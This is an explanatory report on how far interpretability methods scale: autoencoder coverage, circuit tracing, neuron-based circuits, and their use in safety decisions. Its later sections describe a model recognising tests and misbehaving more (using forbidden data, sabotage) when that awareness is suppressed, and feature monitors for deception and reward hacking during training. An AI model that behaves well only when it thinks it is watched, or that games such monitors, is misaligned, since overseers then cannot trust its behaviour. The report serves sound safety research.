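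Concepts this rare could matter for safety. A developer might want to find a feature for an unusual form of deception, or for a weapon that people seldom write about. Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the autoencoder's training data or in Sonnet's, because the two were so similar. If it is the autoencoder's, researchers can lower the threshold for chosen subjects by training the autoencoder on more text about them, but this only works for subjects they know to look for.

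### What it would cost to find everything

Nobody knows how many features a frontier model has, or whether "all the features" is a meaningful goal. OpenAI wrote that mapping the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of them. Readers of *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on a web forum, suggested smaller numbers for Sonnet. One guessed 67 million, based on the size of the residual stream. Another guessed that a 70-billion-parameter model memorises about 6 billion bits, divided that by 12 bits per feature, and got 500 million, but doubted that autoencoders would work with so many features.

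Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied. They wrote that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model did.

Arithmetic for a hypothetical model makes this plausible. With 100 layers and a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions, the model would have about 120 billion parameters. At 20,000 weights per feature, as in the 2023 estimate by Bricken and colleagues, a billion features for one layer would need 20 trillion weights, about 170 times as many as the whole model. Autoencoders for all 100 layers would need nearly 17,000 times as many weights as the model. Since compute per token grows roughly with the number of weights, training these autoencoders on just 1% of the model's training text would still take about 170 times the compute used to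 train the model. Efficient software can skip inactive features when computing the reconstruction, but a standard encoder still has to score every feature on every token.

Templeton and colleagues called this compute requirement untenable and asked for much more efficient algorithms. Later methods have reduced the compute needed for partial coverage. TopK training with fewer dead features wastes less of the dictionary. According to Barez and colleagues, training a full set of cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B took about 3,844 hours on H100 GPUs, which a company can afford. But the compute needed rises steeply for deeper models, and they attribute the scarcity of studies using these tools partly to the difficulty of training them at scale.

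Covering every layer takes a lot of compute, even for small models and modest dictionaries. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope contained more than 400 autoencoders, covering all layers of models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and some layers of one with 27 billion. Shi and colleagues report that it took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. The Jacobian lens takes far less compute, but it describes only a small part of the activations. So the statement from 2024 still holds for sparse autoencoders, and no method that uses less compute has come close to listing everything in a frontier model.

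### What autoencoders leave out

If the missing third of the variance consisted only of rare features, a large enough dictionary would eventually recover it. The evidence suggests that part of it is something else. Gao and colleagues had already found a floor in GPT-4's reconstruction error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 models. For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model, Shi and colleagues give their fitted curve for the unexplained share of variance as

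$$\text{unexplained} \approx 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. A dictionary of 16,000 features leaves about 31% unexplained on this curve, and one of a million leaves about 22%. The curve never drops below 18.6%, although nobody has trained dictionaries large enough to confirm that.

Next, Engels and colleagues asked whether the error could be predicted from the original activations. They fitted a matrix $B$ that gives the best linear prediction of the error, and so split it in two:

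$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{r(x)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The reasoning is that any ordinary features the autoencoder missed are directions in $x$, so a linear map should recover much of what they contribute. The part of the error that $B$ cannot predict is therefore less likely to consist of missing features. The linear prediction accounted for between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half.

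As dictionaries grew with the number of active features held fixed, the linear error in the middle layers shrank while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In other layers the nonlinear error fell somewhat. Engels and colleagues also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are modest but consistent with the nonlinear error containing fewer undiscovered features.

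Engels and colleagues kept the feature directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower but better search for which features should be active on each token. This cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error. They also found that large autoencoders do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones, so adding features doesn't help all tokens equally.

The nonlinear error affects the model's output. When Engels and colleagues ran Gemma on the reconstruction with one part of the error added back, each part repaired the damage to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, because they raise the loss more than random changes of the same size. Follow-up studies found that this difference disappears when the errors are compared with shifts toward another real activation,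 which is a fairer test.

This shows that the unexplained part matters for prediction on average, but not what it does. The studies do not address whether it plays a role in behaviour such as deception.

Training an autoencoder on a single subject reduces the linear part of its error, but not the nonlinear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares autoencoders trained only on clinical text with Google DeepMind's general-purpose ones for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error on clinical text, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. They seem to have used their capacity for medical features that the general-purpose ones lacked. This is useful for a medical application, but it gives up coverage of other subjects.

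### Why a count of features is not a measure of coverage

Announcements about autoencoders often lead with the number of features, such as 16 million or 34 million, which is a setting the researchers choose. Even the number of live features is a poor measure of how many of the model's own concepts they have found, and one reason is feature splitting. Sonnet's smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The additional features may pick out real distinctions, but they are not ten new concepts comparable to the first.

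Splitting can occur even when the data contains no additional features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset with exactly two underlying features, each a cloud of points in 100 dimensions. Across a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Training an autoencoder on such data therefore favors learning hundreds of features instead of two.

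Absorption causes the opposite problem, where a feature seems to cover a concept but misses some of its cases. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $w_1$ and the word "short" by a perpendicular direction $w_2$, both of length 1. On the word "short", the activation is $w_1 + w_2$. An autoencoder with a feature for each direction has to activate both, for a total penalty of 2. If the "short" feature has the direction $w_1 + w_2$ instead, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty that Templeton and colleagues used for Sonnet falls to about 1.4, the length of the combined direction.

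Researchers found this case in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A feature that looked like a good detector of words beginning with S did not respond to "short", and a feature for "short" was active in its place. Across many autoencoders, the measured rate of absorption for first letters reached about 35% and rose with dictionary size. The rate depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and they tested only spelling. Still, because of absorption, a person who finds a feature labelled "deception" cannot assume that it is active whenever the model represents deception.

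Labels can also overstate how much of a feature's activity they describe. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge only when it is strongly active. By Anthropic's own automated ratings, the text is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time the feature is active at all. One reader replied that weak activations matter less to the model's predictions. That is a fair defence of the label, but weak activations still have some effect.

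Counts also vary from one training run to the next. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders with the same design and data but different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. If two runs each produced 12 million live features and shared half of them, they would produce 18 million different features in total. A third run would add more, so none of these totals would be the number of features in the model.

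The forum critique tried a similar check on Sonnet by hand. It took 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed for the smallest dictionary, looked for related ones in the list for the largest, and found 7. This is weak evidence because Anthropic's lists were not exhaustive. One reader gave 80% odds that a proper search would turn up at least some of the missing ones.

Some features also appear to be combinations of simpler ones. Shi and colleagues describe a study that trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 autoencoder. The second autoencoder had 2,304 features, used about four of them to reconstruct each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The study also found that some features in larger dictionaries add information that smaller dictionaries lack.

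A newer method breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations, and gives a steadier count of the components in use. Researchers tested it on a language model with 67 million parameters, which is smaller than GPT-2 small from 2019. When they varied the number of available components from half to four times their main setting, the number in use stayed between roughly 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders for the same model, the number of live features grew with the size of the dictionary. A stable count might eventually give researchers something to measure coverage against, but nobody has yet reported one for a much larger model.

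## Judging whether the computation itself is explained

A complete, correctly labelled list of the features at one layer would not show how a model produced its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If a researcher found a "Texas" feature active halfway through the layers, the same list of features would fit two explanations. The model may derive the state from the city, and then the capital from the state. Or it may have memorised during training that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" in sentences like this, in which case "Texas" is active only because Dallas is in Texas and has no effect on the answer.

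To tell them apart, the researcher has to find out what activated "Texas" and what "Texas" then changed. Anthropic's circuit tracing is the best-known attempt to do this on a commercial model. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in March 2025. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Haiku, with the Dallas prompt as its first example.

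### How circuit tracing works

The method uses a cross-layer transcoder as a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. An MLP block is nonlinear, so the effect of one feature on its output depends on whatever else is active. In the transcoder, each active feature simply adds its own contribution:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

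Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $a^\ell$ holds the strengths of the features detected there. $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ maps the features detected at layer $k$ to their contributions to layer $\ell$, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of the MLP block at layer $\ell$. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers, with about 235 active on an average token.

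Replacing all the MLP outputs with these predictions gives a **replacement model**. The attention heads work as before, but errors in early layers now feed into later ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that the best replacement for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test tokens. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the result. The 50% figure is for the research model, although people sometimes quote it as if it described Haiku. Haiku's transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the research model's 11.5%, so there is no reason to expect better agreement there.

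Half is too low for explaining particular answers, so the researchers correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. At each layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the predicted one. They also freeze the attention patterns (which determine the tokens each head reads from) and the rescaling factors at the values the original model computed. The corrected version, called the local replacement model, reproduces the original's output exactly. This match is no evidence that the features explain anything, because the error terms would produce it even with a very poor transcoder.

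With these parts frozen, features affect one another linearly, and the researchers can split each feature's input into separate contributions. The result is an **attribution graph**, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

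where $a_s$ is the strength of the source, $w_{s\to t}$ is how strongly it feeds the target on this prompt, and $h_t$ is the target's total input. To take invented numbers, a "say Austin" feature might have a total input of 10, with 5 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 2 from error terms. A fifth of its input would then have no explanation.

Nothing feeds into an error node, so tracing influence backwards from the answer ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node. Ameisen and colleagues define the replacement score as the share of influence that traces back to the prompt. In one of their published graphs it was 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer started in error nodes, which nobody can interpret. A graph for the same prompt scored only 0.37 when it was built from separate transcoders for each layer.

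Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph needs heavier pruning before people can read it. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87 for completeness, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand, because no automatic grouping they tried was good enough.

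Everything up to this point describes the substitute, so it only supplies hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. In one broad check, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Changes made in the substitute and in the original have fairly similar effects one layer later, but the effects become very different over many layers.

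### From Dallas to Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, "Dallas" features feed "Texas" features, "capital" features feed "say a capital" features, and both chains lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that does not depend on this two-step reasoning. So the model both derives the answer through Texas and uses something closer to a memorised association.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, noted which "California" features were active, and then activated those features in the Dallas prompt while suppressing "Texas". The model answered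 "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the intermediate step is real.

The changed answers are stronger evidence than the changes in intermediate features. Lindsey and colleagues hold part of the model fixed while they intervene, so some of the intermediate effects agree with the graph automatically. They therefore give the most weight to the model's output.

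### How many prompts it explains

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, and they developed the method and chose the prompts themselves. They add that even the successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic likewise told the public that the method sheds light on "a part of what happens" when Claude responds.

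The quarter and the 50% agreement rate measure different things on different models, and neither is a percentage of the model explained. Each graph also covers only one token choice. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours, not counting validation. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours.

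Many of the failures come from freezing the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but didn't show how the model singled out 1945. The researchers found a few "correct answer" features by hand and guessed at the rest. Google DeepMind's 2023 study of Chinchilla also only partly explained the attention heads involved in answering multiple-choice questions.

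Unusual text causes a different failure. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to catch unusual behaviour. Graphs also show only active features by default, although a model's answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. For instance, Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active unless a familiar name suppresses them, and that suppression is part of why it answers.

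A transcoder learns to reproduce the model's MLP outputs, but even one with no error could compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" as an example. Transcoders trained separately for each layer show a chain of seven steps in which "Copenhagen" features keep reinforcing one another. The cross-layer transcoder replaces the chain with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up its answer over several layers, the graph hides that.

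Their study of arithmetic comes closer to explaining a whole subject rather than one prompt. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and studied the features active on at least 10 of them. For 36 + 59, one group of features determines that the answer ends in 5, other groups estimate its size, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 of 59 is suppressed, but Haiku answered 91. So even in a subject this orderly, an explanation that gets the structure right still mispredicts some answers.

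### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

Error terms and doubts about faithfulness arise because researchers study a substitute for the model. Studying neurons avoids both problems, since neurons are part of the model, but researchers had largely given up on them because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues at the research lab Transluce, January 2026) argues that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Several had used the MLP block's output, a vector that mixes the contributions of all its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's own value, just before the block mixes them. This change alone made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also used a better method for estimating how much each neuron matters, which needs one backward pass instead of ten.

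Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta with about 459,000 neurons. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the size of that preference. To score a circuit $C$, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and computed

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all neurons set to their averages. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone preserves the full preference. They also ran the reverse test, in which they removed the circuit and checked that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both, which is as small as the circuits that others had built from autoencoder features.

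That score measures only the choice between two forms of one verb, so it leaves out what makes the model expect a verb in the first place. Setting the other neurons to their averages also preserves whatever they do identically for every test sentence, and the attention heads still run. When Arora and colleagues included connections as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness.

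Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example. Their automatic method picked out 257 neurons in Llama, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with learned features in Haiku, and intervening on five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Changing one "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 similar questions. The two accounts are impressively similar, given that they come from different models and use different units. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand after reading their descriptions, with the published account as a guide, and the other 234 also had high scores. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

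Researchers still disagree about which unit is better. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly beat neurons on all their measures. Arora and colleagues reply that this comparison simply dropped weakly active neurons and never ran the full tracing method on them. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) still assume that circuits of raw neurons are hard to read, and build theirs from autoencoder features in models of up to 9 billion parameters. The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), "Many Transcoder Features Are Neurons in Disguise", suggests a compromise.

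### The claim that networks are "already clean"

In October 2026, Cammarata made a much more ambitious argument for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for Goodfire. He argues that the field misread its early evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He helped produce that evidence in 2019, when he and Chris Olah found an image-recognition circuit that seemed to spread a "car" feature over unrelated "dog" neurons. The circuit became a standard illustration of superposition. Cammarata now thinks that nothing later in the network reads that combination of neurons, so it was not a hidden car feature.

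The essay's best-known numbers come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba. A neuron in this kind of model can be strongly positive or negative, and the network can use the two directions for different purposes, so Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3.

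For comparison, OpenAI's 2023 automated study of neurons, which Cammarata started, rated about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer model designs. He also thinks many neurons that looked muddled had started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last uses would call them unrelated, because "do it yourself" does not contain "iy".

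Cammarata says the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is treated as a single thing. His "Titanic" neuron also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An auditor who looked only at strong activations would conclude that it responds to one thing, but including the weak ones would give either one broad category or several related ones, depending on how the auditor groups them. In small samples of strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%. He considers the exact score unimportant and included it because early readers wanted a rough number.

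Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure. A neuron that detects one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, then both poles have one job in about 81% of neurons, and those two jobs may differ. Counting poles is reasonable, since the network can respond differently to each sign, but it doesn't show that 90% of neurons have one job. Even a small unexplained share is a large number of poles. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, so 2 to 4% of its poles would be about 65,000 to 130,000.

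Ignoring weak activations would be fair if they did nothing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports a test of this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero in the experts (the groups of neurons selected for each token) raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

As with autoencoders, whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the comparison. Under the same invented scaling law as before, with a loss of 2.0, a reducible part of 1.2 and an exponent of 0.05, it would be equivalent to losing about 60% of the training compute. The weak activations matter less individually than the strong ones, but together they contribute a good deal to the model's performance.

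The 92.2% also excludes an expert that runs on every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not alter. In a LessWrong reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) included that expert and found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, instead of 7.8%. Choosing the neurons more efficiently lowers this to 12% for the same rise in loss.

The reply also tested 23 downloadable models with up to 35 billion parameters, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

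| Family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These numbers don't measure whether each neuron is interpretable, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% estimate, though a labelling study is planned. Even if the estimate is right, reading one label per second for the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token would take more than three days, and the reader would still not know how the neurons work together. Subject–verb agreement needs only 200 neurons because they only have to preserve one choice between two words.

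Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity on a single model of 35 billion parameters, so their numbers do not settle the claim about models the size of Kimi K3. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a similar concern about the texts, since neurons may look tidy on familiar text and behave differently elsewhere. The writer asks for tests on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, and on attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This is a reasonable demand, because circuit tracing failed on one such attempt.

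### Why a labelled neuron is not an explained computation

A label usually describes the text on which a neuron is active, but the neuron's effect on the model depends on what it writes to the residual stream, so the label can miss that effect. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs that activate the neuron look unrelated, and its automatic description, which is based on those inputs, does not mention John.

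Cases like this support the proponents of neurons, since neurons seem muddled partly because people look at what activates them rather than what they contribute. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But they also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. The neurons involved mostly represent related concepts, so a person can make sense of them, but no single label explains how the model recalls the fact.

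An arithmetic example shows how a plausible label can misdescribe the computation. Ameisen and colleagues first labeled one feature "the sum ends in 5", based on the text that followed it. The feature responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, an earlier step that leads to a sum ending in 5. They caught the mistake because they could plot the feature's activity on every possible addition problem. Nobody can plot every possible input for refusals or deception, where Ameisen and colleagues expect such errors to be worse.

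Tigges and colleagues do go beyond labels. They trace which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output, and group its activations by the role they play. Their research agents, language models that run experiments, then write a description, which another model uses to predict the neuron's behaviour. Three results support these descriptions:

- The judge could tell text on which the neuron is active from random text with 95% accuracy.
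- Replacing the neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, measured against the most that any such repair could achieve and only where the neuron was strongly active.
- The descriptions were good enough to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the best evidence of the three because it replaces part of the model with the explanation. Telling active text from random text is a much easier test than picking out the passages that activate a neuron across a whole body of text. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 10,000, a judge that errs on 5% of passages would flag about 500 wrongly for each correct one. But repairing 73% of the damage for one neuron does not show what would happen if researchers simulated all the neurons at once. Small errors compounded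 badly when Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block, and they might do so here. Tigges and colleagues claim that neurons are units people can study, while accepting that some have several unrelated meanings. Their results support this claim well, but it is weaker than claiming to have explained the model.

### What would show that most of the computation is explained

Measuring whether a method explains "most of the computation" requires choosing a unit. The unit could be neurons, predicted tokens or kinds of behaviour, and a method might explain 90% of one and very little of another. For understanding why a model acts as it does, the most useful unit is probably the model's decisions, sampled from ordinary use and from the unusual situations that matter for safety.

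A convincing study would start from a random sample of a named frontier model's outputs, including those from long tasks. The researchers would decide in advance what counts as an explanation and report every failure. The closest existing result comes from circuit tracing, where researchers reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure would be far more informative if the prompts had been chosen at random and outsiders had judged the graphs.

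For each output, someone who sees only the explanation should be able to predict what happens under changes that the researchers did not use to build it. The predictor could be another model, since the explanations may be too long for people. Its predictions should be compared with predictions made from the prompt alone, as testingthewaters suggests, because a capable model can often guess the answer without the explanation. The predictor should also estimate how large each effect will be. In the Dallas example, the researchers correctly predicted which kind of answer would change, which is easier than predicting the size of the effect.

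The method also has to fail when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained parameters. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. If a method gives equally good scores on an untrained copy of the model, its scores are not evidence of understanding. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is. For the Dallas prompt, the alternative was memorisation, and the swap to Sacramento ruled it out as the full explanation.

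Finally, the explanations should work together. To test this, researchers would replace both the attention patterns and the MLP blocks with what the explanations predict, add no error terms, and run the whole model. If it still performed like a model trained with, say, 90% of the original compute, and behaved the same way as the original on the unusual cases, the explanations could be missing very little of importance. Nobody has reported such a result for a frontier model. The replacement model for Anthropic's 18-layer network kept the original attention heads and still predicted differently from the original on half of the harder tokens.

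## Finding out whether a safety decision changed

Interpretability meets the third meaning of scaling, use in decisions, if the developer would have trained, monitored or released the model differently if nobody had looked at its internals. No one can rerun the decision, so the evidence has to come from the reasons the developer gives in public.

Those reasons are most convincing when the finding came before the decision, the people deciding cited it, and nothing else would have led them to the same choice. The last condition often fails. If a model's hacking skills already rule out a general release, even an alarming discovery about its internals doesn't change that decision. The effect of a reassuring finding is harder to trace, because outsiders can't tell whether a company released a model because of a clean result or would have released it anyway.

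Public evidence of an effect comes in four grades:

| Grade | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Reported | The developer published an interpretability result alongside its decision |
| Discovery | The result revealed something that the model's behaviour had not |
| Process change | The developer changed training or monitoring because of the result |
| Release | The result settled whether, when or to whom the developer released the model |

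A case can reach a higher grade without meeting every lower one. For example, a company that installs a monitor to read a model's activations has changed its process, even if it has learned nothing new about the model.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic used mechanistic interpretability in a system card for the first time, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The interpretability work focused mainly on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic gave the model 100 "honeypots", invented scenarios that offer a tempting chance to misbehave, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of them, but more than 80% of its responses included a remark that the scenario looked like a test. Its behavior in these tests might therefore be a poor guide to how it acts when the stakes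 appear real.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the final model with a snapshot from earlier in training. Several of the features whose activity had grown most on the misalignment tests concerned fakery or fiction. One was active on false statements and invented terms, and made words such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. On the honeypots, they measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have caused the growth.

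They also exaggerated the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and an older model:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Here $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the new model, and setting it to 1 doubles the difference between its scores and the old model's. The amplified model identified the scenarios as tests more often, and often sooner. This suggested that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes registered a test without mentioning it. The technique needs only the models' output scores, so it could have been used without any features.

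To find out whether the recognition affects behaviour, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions in its activations. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four came from contrasting prompts. For example, subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario" gives a rough direction for fiction.

| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
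|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0 | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most of them either raised misconduct to between 1 and 5% or did not raise it, so the highest result, 8–9%, is not typical. Suppressing ten random features at the same strength produced no misaligned actions across roughly 1,000 responses, which is good evidence that the effect does not come from disturbing the model in general. This control is less informative about the four contrast directions, because the researchers scaled those differently. They also tuned the strengths by trial and error to get the largest effect without garbling the text.

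Anthropic notes that even the suppressed model misbehaved less than Claude Sonnet 4. The honeypot results are weak evidence for this, since the difference between 8 or 9 cases in 100 for the suppressed model and about 11 for Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be chance. The gap on research sabotage is much clearer.

Longer conversations, in which another model played the user, gave similar results. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had to train a content filter with access to user data marked "DO NOT USE". Normally it left the data alone. When the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data while writing that this broke the stated policy. Most of the added misconduct was also passive, with the model going along with a harmful instruction or situation. The researchers did not see it pursue harmful goals of its own.

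They then tested whether the same features matter when nobody interferes with the model, by trying to predict from the features which of 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among responses that did not mention a test, the predictions were only slightly better than chance. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain a small part of why the model behaves well on one occasion and badly on another.

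Anthropic concluded that the model increasingly recognised tests during training, and that this influenced some of its behaviour even when the model did not mention it. It added that this need not involve scheming, because recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. It called for more realistic tests and recommended making white-box audits, which use a model's internals, standard before release.

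This case reaches the discovery grade. Anthropic already knew that Sonnet 4.5 often said it was being tested, but only the interventions showed that its good behaviour partly depended on recognising this. Nothing in the card indicates that the result affected the release. Anthropic released the model with its "ASL-3" safeguards, which protect against theft and misuse, because the model was more capable than Claude Opus 4.1 on many tests and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the safeguards. The card also says that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about behaviour in the real world.

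### Watching the training of Claude Mythos Preview

The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview contains the best public evidence that interpretability changed how a developer trained a frontier model. Anthropic used autoencoder features to monitor reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The monitoring worked as follows:

1. Researchers listed concepts to watch for, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking, which means earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the task.
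2. An automated system found features that matched those concepts by comparing the model's activations on contrasting pairs of texts.
3. The system periodically sampled records of the model's work and flagged any in which a feature's peak activity was in the top 1% of a reference set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups and discarded those where a feature was active for a dull reason, for instance because the model was reading a story about deception.
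5. People read the most worrying groups.

The sorting matters because, with a 1% threshold for each feature, a system monitoring 50 independent features would flag about 40% of ordinary records ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.40$). So the result depends on Claude's reading of text as well as on the features.

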